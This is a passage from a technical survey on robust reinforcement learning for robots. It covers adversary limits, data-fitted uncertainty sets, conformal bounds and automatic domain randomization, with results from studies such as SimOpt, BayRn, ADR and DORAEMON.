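Discounting can also hide serious failures. At γ = 0.99, a reward at step 500 counts for less than 1% of its undiscounted value, so a robot that falls halfway through a run loses little discounted return. One HalfCheetah policy lost 19.9 points of discounted return, just within the tolerance of β = 20, while its total reward fell by 41%, from 3,952 to 2,340. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest using average return instead.

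PD-NUUS only evaluates finished policies, and its effect on training is unknown. A designer could still compare its limits with the accuracy of the robot's sensors. If the limit for angular velocity is below the sensor's error, the robot needs a better sensor or a more robust policy.

### Soft limits on the adversary

All the sets so far have a hard boundary, and the adversary can choose the worst point inside it. Another way to restrain the adversary is to penalize extreme choices or make them unlikely.

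In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, Reddi, Tölle and colleagues (2023) limited how well the adversary chooses its actions. The adversary earns a bonus for acting randomly, multiplied by a number called the temperature. At a very high temperature, the adversary pushes the robot at random, and near zero it makes the most harmful push it can find. Training starts with a high temperature, and the program lowers it as long as the agent's return stays above a threshold.

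The table shows how their results on 15 simulated tasks differ from those of an agent trained without an adversary. The varied conditions included mass and friction.

| Training method | Against a fresh adversary | Under varied conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary at full strength throughout | −5.7% | +10.1% |
| Force limit raised gradually | −14.7% | −3.3% |
| Temperature lowered gradually | +4.2% | +48.7% |

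Restricting the adversary's skill therefore worked better than restricting its force, but the designer still chooses the threshold for each task. By the end of training, the temperature is close to zero, so the force limit again determines how much harm the adversary can do.

*Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (Kim and Sreenath, 2026) uses a divergence penalty instead of searching for the worst environment. The method multiplies the probability of each next state by exp(−η × value) and rescales the results to add up to 1, which makes bad outcomes more likely but none certain. In the four-state example, η = 0.05 raises the probability of the worst state from 0.10 to 0.21 and lowers the expected value from 27 to 22.9. The new probabilities have a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.10 from the nominal ones. The designer sets a budget for this divergence, and a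 neural network learns the η that uses the full budget in each state.

A second budget applies to the physical parameters. The method trains on simulators with different parameters and gives more weight to those where the agent does badly, and the budget limits how far the weights can move from their original values.

Kim and Sreenath tested this on a simulated drone carrying a load on a cable. In training, the load weighed up to 0.25 kg and the cable was up to 0.5 m long. In the test, both were twice the training maximum and the random disturbances were twice as strong. Their drone never crashed, compared with crash rates of 12% for domain randomization and 25% for a standard adversary. They based the rates on 20 runs, and zero crashes in that many runs is consistent with a true rate of up to 14%.

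The divergence budget is the same in every state, whereas reward-preserving attacks adjust the adversary's strength from state to state.

### What the designer still sets

Each method still requires the designer to choose at least one number that sets the overall size of the uncertainty set: Γ, ρ, β or a divergence budget. A number expressed as a loss of return is the easiest to discuss with someone outside the field, provided the return measures something they care about. The designer can choose Γ using the formula or simulated losses, then sweep the parameters to check the result.

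A budget over physical parameters also needs a unit for each parameter. These units are the half-widths of the same hand-set ranges as before, which put friction and mass on a common scale. If the designer doubles the half-width for friction, each unit of the budget allows twice as much change in friction. The 5% bound also requires deviations from the nominal values to be symmetric around zero. It doesn't apply to the delivery robot's payload, which has a nominal value of 0 kg and can only increase. Moving the nominal value to 1 kg would make the range symmetric, but the robot would then train around a payload it may seldom carry.

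The list of parameters is the hardest part to check, because a parameter left off the list can't vary, however large the budget is. With the Go1 robot, for example, no budget over friction and mass would have made up for the missing motor model.

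## Fitting the bounds to data from the target environment

The delivery robot's record lists the basis for its friction range as "unknown; widest range that still trained". The designer could instead base the range on measurements from the buildings where the robot will work. The number of measurements needed depends on whether the designer fits a radius around observed transition probabilities or a distribution over a simulator's parameters.

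### A radius from transition counts

If an environment has a short list of states, a log of past runs shows how often each action in each state led to each next state. The observed frequencies serve as the nominal probabilities, and a ball around them allows for sampling error. Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, give the usual radius:

```
ψ  =  √( (2/n) × log( S × A × 2^S / δ ) )
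```

Here n is the number of times the log contains that action in that state, S is the number of states, A is the number of actions, and δ is the accepted probability that at least one ball doesn't contain the true probabilities. The distance is the sum of the absolute differences, which is twice the total variation and can't exceed 2. Each state-action pair has its own ball, so the set is rectangular.

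The table assumes four actions and δ = 0.05.

| States | Radius with n = 100 | Observations per state and action for a radius of 0.2 | Total observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.52 | 680 | 27,000 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 3,900 | 1.6 million |
| 1,000 | 3.75 | 35,000 | 141 million |

With 1,000 states, the radius is larger than the largest possible distance. The set then excludes nothing, even though the log contains 400,000 transitions.

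The term 2^S causes most of this growth. The distance between two distributions is twice the largest error in the probability of any group of next states. S states form 2^S groups, and the formula has to cover them all. If the designer knew the order of the states from worst to best, only S groups would matter (the worst state, the worst two, and so on), so S could replace 2^S and the radii would be 0.42, 0.52 and 0.60. Designers rarely know the order in advance, but the comparison shows that in a large environment most of the radius guards against errors that can't worsen the policy's performance.

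### Sets that need not contain the true probabilities

Petrik and Russell reduce the radius in two steps. The first uses Bayesian statistics. The designer states a prior, which describes how plausible each set of transition probabilities is before seeing any data. A program combines the prior with the log to get the posterior, then draws many sets of probabilities from it. The program centers the ball on their average and chooses the smallest radius that covers the required share of the draws.

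In one of their examples, an action has led to its three possible next states 3, 2 and 5 times. At 90% confidence for this action alone, the formula gives a radius of 0.94, while a Bayesian calculation with a uniform prior gives about 0.5.

Russel and colleagues also applied the formula to the data they had used to build their Bayesian sets. With equal weights and 95% confidence, the formula's sets guaranteed a return of only 490 on RiverSwim (less than a quarter of the Bayesian figure) and 3.5 on cart-pole (about a seventh). The Bayesian sets hardly helped on the population task. Part of their advantage on the other two tasks may come from the prior, which ruled out any next state missing from the data.

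The second step drops the requirement that the set contain the true probabilities. A set that contains them gives a valid guarantee for every policy and every value function, but the designer needs a guarantee only for the policy that will run. This requires the lowest expected value in the set, computed with that policy's value function, to be no higher than the true expected value. Suppose the expected value of the next state is at least 24 in 95% of the posterior draws. Any set that includes a distribution with an expected value of 24 or less then gives a 95% guarantee for that step.

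The method, called RSVF, works as follows:

1. Start with a guess at the value function.
2. For each state and action, find the level that the expected next value exceeds with the required confidence.
3. Build the smallest ball that includes a distribution at or below that level.
4. Solve the robust problem with these balls, which gives a new value function.
5. If the balls aren't low enough for the new value function, add it to the list and rebuild them to suit every function on the list.

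With one value function on the list, the smallest ball is a single point, a pessimistic guess at the transition probabilities. The procedure may never finish, in which case the program can use the ordinary Bayesian balls instead.

Petrik and Russell tested this on a single step leading to five states worth 1 to 5, with 200 simulated datasets of each size. At 95% confidence, a guarantee should turn out too high about 5% of the time. RSVF's guarantees were too high about that often, but those from the other two kinds of set never were, so those sets were more cautious than they needed to be. On the full RiverSwim task, RSVF gave much tighter guarantees than the Bayesian balls, but none of the guarantees was too high, so even RSVF was too cautious there. In the one-step test, the true probabilities came from the same prior that the Bayesian methods used, so a designer with a poor prior can't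 expect the same 5% error rate.

These sets support a guarantee for one policy and don't describe what the environment might do. A designer who changes the reward has to rebuild them.

More data shrinks any of these sets, but some observations help more than others. *Targeted Uncertainty Reduction in Robust MDPs* (Gadot, Wang and colleagues, 2023) derives how fast the worst-case return changes with the radius and uses this to decide where to reduce uncertainty first. The paper tests the method only in a small tabular environment.

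### Matching simulated movements to real ones

A robot with continuous joint angles almost never visits exactly the same state twice, so it has no useful counts. Its designers can instead fit a distribution over the simulator's parameters. Chebotar, Handa and colleagues (2018), in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop*, introduced a method called SimOpt, which does this in rounds:

1. Start with a normal distribution over the parameters, and train a policy on simulators drawn from it.
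2. Run the policy on the real robot three times and record what the sensors show.
3. Draw 9,600 parameter settings and run the same policy in a simulator with each one.
4. Score each setting by how far its simulated recording is from the real ones.
5. Shift the distribution toward the settings with the best scores, but only by a limited Kullback–Leibler divergence, because the policy may behave unpredictably in very different simulators. Repeat steps 3 to 5 several times with the same real recordings.
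6. Train the policy again on the new distribution, and begin the next round.

The real runs need no reward measurements, only joint angles and the tracked position of an object. In one task, a robot arm had to swing a peg on a soft rope into a hole. The first policy missed, but after two rounds the arm succeeded in 90% of 20 trials. In the other task, an arm opened a drawer in all 20 trials after one round.

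SimOpt fitted 35 parameters for the peg task and 26 for the drawer task, according to the paper's tables. Six real runs can't determine 35 values and all their correlations, so the starting distribution still matters a lot. The peg's density, for example, started at 400 with a standard deviation of about 3 and ended at 400.07. The data may have confirmed the starting value or contained no information about it.

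In a simulated test, SimOpt worked better than randomizing over a single wide range. Chebotar and colleagues placed a cabinet 15 cm from its position in the training simulators. Ordinary randomization would have needed a standard deviation of at least 10 cm to cover that distance, but their agent learned to open the drawer only when the standard deviation was 2 cm. SimOpt started with a narrow distribution and shifted it to match the cabinet's actual position in three rounds, or five when the cabinet was 22 cm away.

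### Searching for the ranges with the best real return

SimOpt assumes that a simulator that moves like the real robot will also train a good policy. Muratore, Eilers and colleagues (2020), in *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization*, optimize the real return directly. Their method, BayRn, treats everything between the choice of ranges and the real return as a black box:

1. Set limits on the mean and variance of each parameter.
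2. Pick several settings within those limits at random, train a policy on each, and measure its return on the real robot.
3. Fit a Gaussian process to the results. This is a statistical model that predicts the return for untried settings and estimates how uncertain each prediction is.
4. Choose the setting with the largest expected improvement, train a policy on it, test it on the robot, and update the model.
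5. Stop when the real return passes a chosen threshold.

Muratore and colleagues tested this on a swinging pendulum with four uncertain parameters and a robot arm with five that flips a ball into a cup. The search set a mean and a variance for each parameter, which meant eight numbers for the pendulum and ten for the arm. On the pendulum, the median policies from BayRn, SimOpt and fixed randomization all succeeded, but results with fixed randomization varied much more. Policies trained only in the nominal environment failed. On the ball task, BayRn transferred better than fixed randomization, and SimOpt couldn't run because the arm recorded no observations.

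The fixed ranges in this comparison came from random draws within the search limits, so an experienced designer might have chosen better ones. Someone also had to set the search limits, which are themselves bounds. For the pendulum, these limits allowed each mean to vary by 20% around its nominal value, and the final means were all within 5% of their nominal values.

Vuong, Vikram and colleagues (2019), in *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer*, had optimized the same objective with a simpler search, using a second simulator in place of the real world. BayRn trains a new policy from scratch for every setting it tries. To reduce this training, Huang, Sontakke and colleagues (2023), in *BayRnTune*, continue training an earlier policy instead. Continuing from the most recent policy worked best overall, while continuing from the policy trained on the most similar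 ranges worked well on only one of three benchmark tasks.

| Study | Data from the target | Parameters fitted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chebotar and colleagues | three recorded runs per round | 35 and 26 | 90% and 100% success on real arms |
| Muratore and colleagues | real returns only | 4 and 5 | more reliable than fixed randomization on real machines |
| Vuong and colleagues | returns in a second simulator | 9 and 15 | average return 102% and 80% above the default ranges |
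| Huang and colleagues | returns in a simulator with hidden parameters | 1 to 6 | reward of 56 against 14 for a wide fixed range, on a walking robot held up by balloons |

Vuong and colleagues used default ranges with a variance of 1 for every parameter, regardless of its units, so their gains are relative to a crude starting point.

BayRn and SimOpt also fail in different ways. Muratore and colleagues saw SimOpt settle on extreme parameter values, which produced a useless policy. That policy produced poor recordings for the next fit, and so on in a "downward spiral". BayRn avoids this spiral because it never compares recordings, but a low return counts against the range even when the cause was an unlucky training run.

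### Fitting to logged data

All of these methods run half-trained policies on the target system, which is unacceptable for a robot that could injure someone or a machine that has to stay in production. *DROPO* (2022) fits the distribution before any policy exists, using safely collected data, such as recordings of a person guiding the robot by hand. It looks for the parameter distribution that makes the simulator most likely to produce the recorded data.

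Likelihood fitting determines the width of a range as well as its center. Suppose ten recorded slides imply friction values with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.05. A distribution that is too narrow makes the outlying slides nearly impossible, and one that is too wide makes the slides less likely overall. Assuming normal distributions, a standard deviation of 0.05 makes the ten slides 24 times as likely as 0.1 does, and about 3,200 times as likely as 0.025 does. The fit therefore penalizes ranges that are too narrow more than ranges that are too wide. The fitted spread includes measurement error as well as real variation in friction between the robot's floors.

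In simulation, *DROPO*'s fits converged to the true distributions. Policies trained on the fitted distributions also worked on real robots without further training. Like SimOpt and BayRn, DROPO was designed for average-case training, so worst-case training still requires cutting off the fitted distributions, for example at two standard deviations.

None of these methods has replaced hand tuning. A common compromise is to fit the center of the uncertainty set to data and choose its width by hand, as Baik and Lee did for their kitchen robot.

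### Calibrated radii and conformal prediction

Some recent work focuses on whether an uncertainty set contains the truth as often as it should. Conformal prediction can achieve this coverage by counting, without assuming a particular distribution. It requires only that the calibration data and the future case come from the same source, in no special order.

For the delivery robot, the designer could measure friction at randomly chosen spots on its future routes and use the lowest reading as the lower bound. With 19 readings, there is a 1 in 20 chance that the next random spot has less friction than all of them. This figure is an average over all the sets of 19 readings the designer might have collected, so the chance may be higher for the actual set. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes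 this guarantee from a stronger one, which holds with a stated confidence for the readings actually collected. To be 95% confident that the lower bound covers at least 95% of spots, the designer needs 59 readings, while 30 readings give 79% confidence.

The same counting works for many parameters if the designer reduces each environment to a single number. With 30 parameters, the designer could measure all of them at 59 sites, add up the scaled deviations at each site, and use the largest total as the limit. The resulting set covers 95% of sites with 95% confidence, however the parameters are correlated, as long as the designer fixed the nominal values and scales beforehand. This solves the coverage problem of 30 separate ranges but requires 59 complete sets of measurements.

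Long and colleagues compare conformal prediction with adding a Wasserstein radius to the observed distribution. Conformal bounds depend on the few most extreme readings, so they can overshoot when those readings are far apart. A well-chosen radius may avoid this, but calculating one with a guarantee requires facts about the unknown distribution. If the target environment differs from the calibration data, both methods need a limit on how much it differs. A designer who measured the floors in summer has to guess how much slipperier they get in winter.

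The radius can also depend on the situation. Guo (2026), in *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trained a neural network to choose a Wasserstein radius each day for a portfolio of 20 stocks. The target was a radius that exceeded the forecast error on 90% of days, but it did so on only about 76%, because the training also rewarded small radii and good investment results. The learned radius was about 30% smaller on average than the best fixed radius, and the portfolio returned 26.3% a year instead of 27.5%. When Guo removed the calibration term from the training objective, the radius shrank to 1 and never exceeded the error, and the portfolio lost money. Guo suggests correcting the coverage afterwards with conformal prediction.

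Neither study trained a control policy. Guo's portfolio is a series of one-step decisions, in which today's choice doesn't affect tomorrow's prices. Long and colleagues tested their methods on image classification, multiple-choice questions and forecasts of how vehicles will move. A robot's actions, however, determine which states it visits next, so a radius calibrated on one policy's data may be wrong for the next policy. A robust agent might even favor states where the network set the radius too small. Long and colleagues list several existing uses of conformal prediction in control, including planning around moving obstacles and safety filters for reinforcement learning, but these mostly check or constrain a controller's predictions rather than choose the uncertainty set it trains on.

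### How a good fit can give bad bounds

Different parameter values can produce the same data. The force needed to push a box at constant speed depends on its mass times its friction coefficient, so a 10 kg box with friction 0.4 and an 8 kg box with friction 0.5 need the same force, but they behave differently when the robot lifts them. Chebotar and colleagues found a similar trade-off between the compliance and damping of their robot's joints, where too much of one could compensate for too much of the other. SimOpt records such links as correlations. A designer who copies only each parameter's range into a box-shaped uncertainty set loses these correlations and lets the adversary combine the heaviest box with the highest friction.

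Whether the data can separate two parameters also depends on what the robot did while recording. Du, Watkins and colleagues (2021), in *Auto-Tuned Sim-to-Real Transfer*, note that contact friction has no visible effect until a policy is good enough to touch the object. They therefore alternate between training the policy and fitting the simulator. Their model uses camera images to predict whether each parameter is too high or too low, rather than its exact value, and the program corrects the parameter by a small step. Across six simulated tasks, starting with parameters wrong by a factor of two, the method matched or beat ordinary randomization. The gains were largest where the fit came closest to the true values, and some dynamics parameters remained hard to learn.

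Rare events cause a different problem because the log may not contain them. If a floor is wet on one run in 1,000, a log of 200 runs has an 82% chance of containing no wet floors, and a range fitted to such a log would reflect only dry ones. The problem is worse when the method treats missing events as impossible, as Petrik and Russell did in their comparison to keep the formula's sets from becoming too large. With 100 observations, a transition with a true probability of 1% has a 37% chance of never appearing, and the set would then exclude it. Operators who avoid dangerous conditions while recording make such gaps more likely. More data of the same kind helps only slowly, so the designer has to add known hazards to the fitted range by hand.

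Finally, a fitted range can compensate for errors in the simulator that no parameter represents. If the simulator leaves out a motor delay, the fit may raise the joint damping to slow the simulated robot. The simulation then matches the recordings, and the policy may even work, since *DROPO* reports good policies despite effects its simulator lacked. But the extra damping imitates the delay only for movements like the recorded ones. In the peg experiment of Chebotar and colleagues, the width of the simulated rope's segments rose from 0.004 to 0.007. This may have corrected a poor initial guess or compensated for something else about the rope, and measuring the real rope would show which.

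Methods that fit to the return are even less likely to find the true value. For Huang and colleagues' balloon robot, the search chose a friction coefficient of 1.7, which differs from the true value. They suspect that a jumping gait is easier to learn on a high-friction floor and also works on many other floors. The value 1.7 was therefore useful for training, but it would mislead an auditor who took it as a measurement of the floor's friction.

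A designer can check for absorbed errors by fitting the parameters twice, once to slow movements and once to fast ones. If the two fits differ by more than their stated uncertainty, something is missing from the simulator.

### Narrowing the set after deployment

The robot itself collects the most relevant data after training. In *Robust Policy Learning over Multiple Uncertainty Sets*, Xie, Sodhani and colleagues (2022) trained policies that receive the uncertainty set as an input. Their goal, which they call multi-set robustness, is for one policy to perform well in the worst case for any set it is given. The designer can then supply the bounds at deployment instead of fixing them before training.

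The SIRSA method also narrows the uncertainty set during a run. A group of neural networks estimates the parameters from the latest movements and the current set. The average of their estimates becomes the center of the new set, and the spread of the estimates becomes its width. SIRSA trains the policy to do well on the worst part of the remaining set.

The distinction between parameters that the robot can and can't identify is important here. In one task, a robot arm has to put a peg into one of two boxes. The nearer box takes only small pegs, and the farther one takes any size. The arm can find out how strongly it responds to commands after a few movements, but it can't learn the size of the peg without trying it. SIRSA should therefore adapt to the first and stay cautious about the second. (Formally, a parameter value is non-identifiable if some other value would have produced the same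 data with the same probabilities.)

The table compares four methods. Each score is the lowest return over 50 random environments from a set, averaged over 20 new sets and ten training runs.

| Task | Uncertain parameters | One fixed set | Set as an input | Identification only | SIRSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering around an obstacle | 2 | 36.3 | 37.1 | 37.6 | 37.9 |
| Four-legged robot | 6 | 172 | 183 | 174 | 188 |
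| Half-cheetah | 8 | 2,272 | 3,806 | 3,774 | 4,146 |
| Peg insertion | 2 | 43 | 71 | 74 | 83 |

On the first two tasks, the differences are small compared with the variation between training runs. On half-cheetah, averaging five policies, each suited to a different environment from the set, scored 3,988, so SIRSA isn't needed for much of the gain. The test is also mild, because 50 random draws over eight parameters are unlikely to come near the worst corner. An adversary might have found much lower returns.

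When the half-cheetah policies were given the entire range of every parameter, SIRSA scored 4,281, compared with 1,516 for the policy trained on one fixed set. This result matters most for choosing bounds because it shows that an agent that can narrow the set itself loses less performance when the designer makes the set too wide. SIRSA also did better than most of the other methods when the true parameters lay outside the initial set, because its estimates can move beyond the initial bounds.

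All of this was in simulation, with parameters that were either identifiable within one step or not identifiable at all. The policy doesn't make test movements to learn more. The width of the narrowed set is also uncalibrated, so the networks can give similar estimates that are all wrong. Xie and colleagues tested a half-cheetah whose parameters changed every 50 steps, and SIRSA again scored highest, but each change stayed within the initial set and affected the robot immediately. A delivery robot could estimate the friction of a dry corridor within a few steps and still have no information about a wet floor around the next corner, so its friction range should stay wide for floors it has not yet touched.

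## Widening the ranges as the agent improves

Training on a very wide range from the start can stop an agent from learning at all. Automatic domain randomization (ADR) starts at the nominal values and widens a range whenever the agent performs well at its edge. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method at OpenAI to replace the hand-tuned ranges of the team's earlier robot hand. The agent trains entirely in simulation, so ADR needs no data from the target environment beyond the measurements used to set the nominal values.

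### How ADR moves a boundary

Each parameter has a lower and an upper boundary, and both start at its nominal value. The program then repeats four steps:

1. Pick a parameter at random, and toss a coin to choose its lower or upper boundary.
2. Set the parameter to exactly that boundary, and draw all the other parameters from their current ranges.
3. Run the agent, and add its score to a list for that boundary.
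4. When the list is long enough, average it and empty it. If the average is at or above a high threshold, move the boundary outward by one step. If it is at or below a low threshold, move the boundary inward by one step. Otherwise, leave it.

Between these tests, the agent trains in environments drawn from the current ranges. It also learns from the test runs.

The table uses invented numbers to show how the delivery robot's friction range changes over seven updates. The nominal value is 0.7 and the step is 0.05. A boundary moves outward if at least 90% of 200 test episodes succeed, and inward if at most 50% do.

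| Update | Boundary tested | Success | Move | New range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | lower, 0.70 | 97% | out | 0.65 to 0.70 |
| 2 | upper, 0.70 | 96% | out | 0.65 to 0.75 |
| 3 | lower, 0.65 | 94% | out | 0.60 to 0.75 |
| 4 | lower, 0.60 | 71% | none | 0.60 to 0.75 |
| 5 | upper, 0.75 | 97% | out | 0.60 to 0.80 |
| 6 | lower, 0.60 | 92% | out | 0.55 to 0.80 |
| 7 | lower, 0.55 | 46% | in | 0.60 to 0.80 |

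Between updates 4 and 6, the robot practiced on floors with friction near 0.60, and its success rate there rose from 71% to 92%. By update 7, the payload range had also grown, so the tests at 0.55 included heavier parcels than before. The friction boundary therefore depends partly on how much the other ranges have widened.

Chance can also make the ranges somewhat wider than the high threshold would allow if the tests measured success exactly. If the true success rate at a boundary is 88%, a test of 200 episodes still reaches 90% about one time in five. The program keeps testing, so the boundary will probably move out within a few tests, and it moves back only if success falls to 50%.

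### Results on the robot hand

Akkaya and colleagues compared ADR with hand-set ranges on a task in which a five-fingered robot hand turns a block to one target orientation after another. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, got stuck or reached 50 targets. They ran each policy ten times on the real hand.

To measure the overall width of the ranges, they used the average of the logarithms of the widths, which they call entropy:

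```
entropy  =  (1/n) × [ log(width of range 1) + … + log(width of range n) ]
```

If every range doubles in width, the entropy rises by log 2, or 0.69.

| Ranges | Training time | Entropy | Targets reached, simulation | Targets reached, real hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set by hand | 13.8 days | −0.35 at most | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| ADR, early in the run | 0.6 days | −0.88 | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| ADR, midway | 4.4 days | −0.14 | 34.4 | 3.2 |
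| ADR, late | 13.8 days | 0.13 | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| ADR, longest run | extended, with more computers | 0.39 | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The fairest comparison is between the two policies that trained for 13.8 days on the same hardware. They scored about the same in simulation, but the ADR policy reached five times as many targets on the real hand. The entropies imply that its ranges were about 1.6 times as wide as those the other policy could handle.

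But the hand-set ranges came from the team's 2018 project, and the team had since changed both the robot and the simulator. The 2018 policy originally averaged 18.8 targets, but only 4.0 on the new setup. Nobody retuned the ranges by hand for that setup, so the experiment shows that ADR can spare a team that work, but not that it would have beaten freshly tuned ranges. ADR's 13.3 is also still below the original 18.8.

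The team then had the robot hand attempt a fixed sequence of 43 moves on a Rubik's cube. After two weeks of training, the policy with manually set ranges completed 1.8 moves on average, and the ADR policy completed 3.8. An ADR policy trained for months at a larger scale averaged 26.8 moves and finished the sequence in two of ten trials. No policy with manually set ranges got that much training, so some of the improvement may come from the extra training rather than from ADR.

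Akkaya and colleagues also tested whether gradual widening matters once the final ranges are known. They took four sets of ranges that ADR had reached and trained new policies from scratch on each, keeping the ranges fixed. All four learned more slowly than the policy trained with ADR, and learning was slower with wider ranges. A designer who already has trustworthy bounds can therefore still use ADR to widen the ranges gradually to those bounds.

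### The vectorised version

In *DeXtreme*, Handa, Allshire and colleagues (2022) repeated the block task at NVIDIA with a cheaper, four-fingered hand and much less computing power. Their vectorised ADR runs 16,384 simulated hands at once on each of eight graphics processors. At any time, 40% of the hands are testing boundaries. Each boundary has a queue of 256 results. The program widens a range if the hands in its queue reached more than 20 targets in a row on average, and narrows it if they averaged fewer than 5.

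Handa and colleagues started from hand-set ranges instead of single values. The numbers below multiply the nominal values, except for the last row.

| Parameter | Starting range | Range after ADR |
|---|---|---|
| Friction of the hand | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.54 to 1.58 |
| Friction of the block | 0.3 to 0.9 | 0.01 to 1.60 |
| Joint damping | 0.75 to 1.5 | 0.43 to 1.6 |
| Motor effort | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.9 to 2.49 |
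| Chance that a reading of the block's position is delayed | 0 to 0.05 | 0 to 0.47 |

In 30 trials each on the real robot hand, run in sets of ten on different days, the ADR policies reached an average of 25 targets in a row and the policies with manually tuned ranges reached 12. The medians were closer, at 17 and 10, because a few very long runs (one of 112 targets) raised the ADR average. The ADR policies had also trained for longer, 60 hours compared with 34.

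Handa and colleagues acknowledge that ADR "does not model the joint distribution", so it does not account for how parameters interact. The final ranges can therefore depend on which range grows first. Suppose the delivery robot can manage either a heavy payload or weak motors, but not both. If the payload range grows first, most tests of weak motors include heavy payloads and fail, so the motor range stays narrow. In another run, the motor range might grow first and keep the payload range narrow. As a partial remedy, Handa and colleagues ran ADR separately on each of the eight processors, so the agent trained on eight different sets of ranges.

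ADR has since worked on other robots. *Learning to Grasp the Ungraspable with Emergent Extrinsic Dexterity* (Zhou and Held, 2022) used it to widen the ranges of object size, density and friction for a robot arm with a simple two-fingered gripper. The arm learned to tip flat objects up against the wall of a bin to grasp them, and succeeded in 78% of its real-world trials.

### What the tests cost

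With 30 parameters there are 60 boundaries. At 200 test episodes each, one sweep takes

```
30 × 2 × 200  =  12,000 episodes
```

and moves each boundary by at most one step. Ten steps in each direction need at least 120,000 episodes. On a physical robot, at a minute per episode, a single sweep would take 200 hours. But one of Handa and colleagues' graphics processors has about 6,550 simulated hands testing boundaries at any time, so it could finish a sweep in two rounds.

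The number of episodes grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so 60 parameters would need 24,000 episodes per sweep. Testing combinations of ranges would take far more, because ADR puts only one parameter at its limit in each test. But this means ADR almost never tests the corners of the resulting box. Suppose the robot fails only when the payload is at its heaviest and motor strength is in the weakest tenth of its range. Then only one in ten tests of the payload boundary fails, and the 90% success rate is high enough for the range to widen further. An adversary given the final box is likely to find such combinations.

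### Maximizing spread subject to a success rate

Tiboni, Klink and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization*, object that ADR uses its data inefficiently. In the original implementation, about half of the training runs had a parameter fixed at a boundary, and each result could help move only that boundary. Their method, DORAEMON, adjusts all the ranges at once using ordinary training runs. After each batch of runs, it solves

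```
maximize     the entropy of the sampling distribution
subject to   success rate under the new distribution  ≥  α
             KL divergence of the new distribution from the old  ≤  ε
```

Entropy again measures spread, and is highest when the distribution is uniform over the allowed range. The second condition keeps the distribution from changing too fast. Each parameter has its own beta distribution, a flexible curve between two fixed limits, which starts as a narrow peak midway between them.

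DORAEMON estimates the success rate under a new distribution by reweighting runs it already has. Suppose a quarter of the runs were on slippery floors, and the agent succeeded in 40% of those and 80% of the others, or 70% overall. The estimated success rate would be about 60% if half the floors were slippery, and about 50% if three quarters were. With α at 50%, the program could raise the share of slippery floors to three quarters, provided the second condition allows it. If the success rate later drops below α, the program moves to the nearby distribution with the highest estimated success rate, even if it is narrower.

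Tiboni and colleagues set α to 0.5 in all their main experiments, because stricter values kept the distribution too narrow and the policies generalized less well. The agent may therefore fail in up to half of its final training environments, some of which may be impossible. Tiboni and colleagues give the example of a cart that has to hold its position on a slope. If its strongest push is half its weight, it can't hold on slopes steeper than 30 degrees in either direction. With α at 0.5, a uniform distribution of slopes up to 60 degrees either way would still satisfy the condition, although half the slopes would be impossible. An auditor therefore can't assume that the robot can handle every condition in the final distribution. In their experiment, the policies still learned to balance on all the feasible slopes.

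In simulation, DORAEMON did better than ADR on all six benchmark tasks, which had between 2 and 13 varying parameters. On two of them, the policy got worse later in training, probably because training included too many hard or impossible environments, so Tiboni and colleagues kept the best version of the policy from each run.

They also had a robot arm push a box with an unknown center of mass to within 3 cm of a target, randomizing 17 parameters in training. The table includes LSDR, an earlier method that fits a normal distribution to maximize the agent's average performance over a reference range that the designer chooses.

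| Training ranges | Success in simulation | Success in 30 real runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 13% |
| Full width from the start | 0.02% | 0% |
| ADR | 30% | 27% |
| LSDR | 38% | 47% |
| DORAEMON | 67% | 60% |

Training on the full ranges from the start failed completely, which is the clearest evidence here for widening them gradually. DORAEMON beat LSDR on the real arm by four runs out of 30, which could be chance, but its lead over ADR probably isn't.

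### Ranges that depend on each other

ADR and DORAEMON treat the parameters as independent. Curtis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-based Domain Randomization for Learning and Sequencing Robotic Skills*, replace the separate ranges with a normalizing flow, a neural network that turns simple random numbers into parameter settings. Its steps are reversible, so a program can calculate how likely any setting is. A flow can produce heavy payloads mainly with strong motors, or concentrate on two separate regions. In the warehouse example, it could generate settings where either corridor is blocked but not both.

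Their method, GoFlow, trains the flow to maximize

```
average return  +  a × entropy  −  b × change from the previous distribution
```

where the designer chooses the weights a and b. GoFlow estimates the return and the entropy from settings drawn uniformly over the full outer range. This helps keep the flow from settling on a small, easy region and never looking elsewhere.

Curtis and colleagues drew 4,096 settings uniformly from the outer range and measured coverage, the share of settings in which a policy exceeded a set return. They compared GoFlow with ADR, DORAEMON, LSDR, training on the full range from the start, and training without randomization. They also reported the average return over the worst tenth of settings.

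| Task | Coverage, GoFlow | Coverage, best alternative | Worst tenth, GoFlow | Worst tenth, best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 13.8% | 10.3% | −821 | −867 |
| Ant | 5.6% | 1.4% | 198 | 368 |
| Quadcopter | 1.0% | 0.7% | −1.0 | −1.8 |
| Four-legged robot | 27.5% | 8.6% | −2.8 | 0.1 |
| Humanoid | 27.4% | 19.5% | 377 | 657 |
| Gear insertion | 3.5% | 1.2% | 14.2 | 12.7 |

GoFlow had the highest average coverage on every task, but it had the best results on the worst tenth in only three tasks. For the four-legged robot and the humanoid, training on the full range from the start gave the best results on the worst tenth. A designer who cares about the worst case may therefore prefer a method with lower average coverage.

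Coverage is low throughout because Curtis and colleagues deliberately chose very wide outer ranges. The four-legged robot's body mass, for instance, ranges from 0 to 200, presumably in kilograms. In some of their tasks, even the middle of the range is infeasible, which puts methods that start there at a disadvantage. Akkaya and colleagues started ADR at measured values, so its poor coverage in this test (at most 7%) is weak evidence of how well it works from a good starting point.

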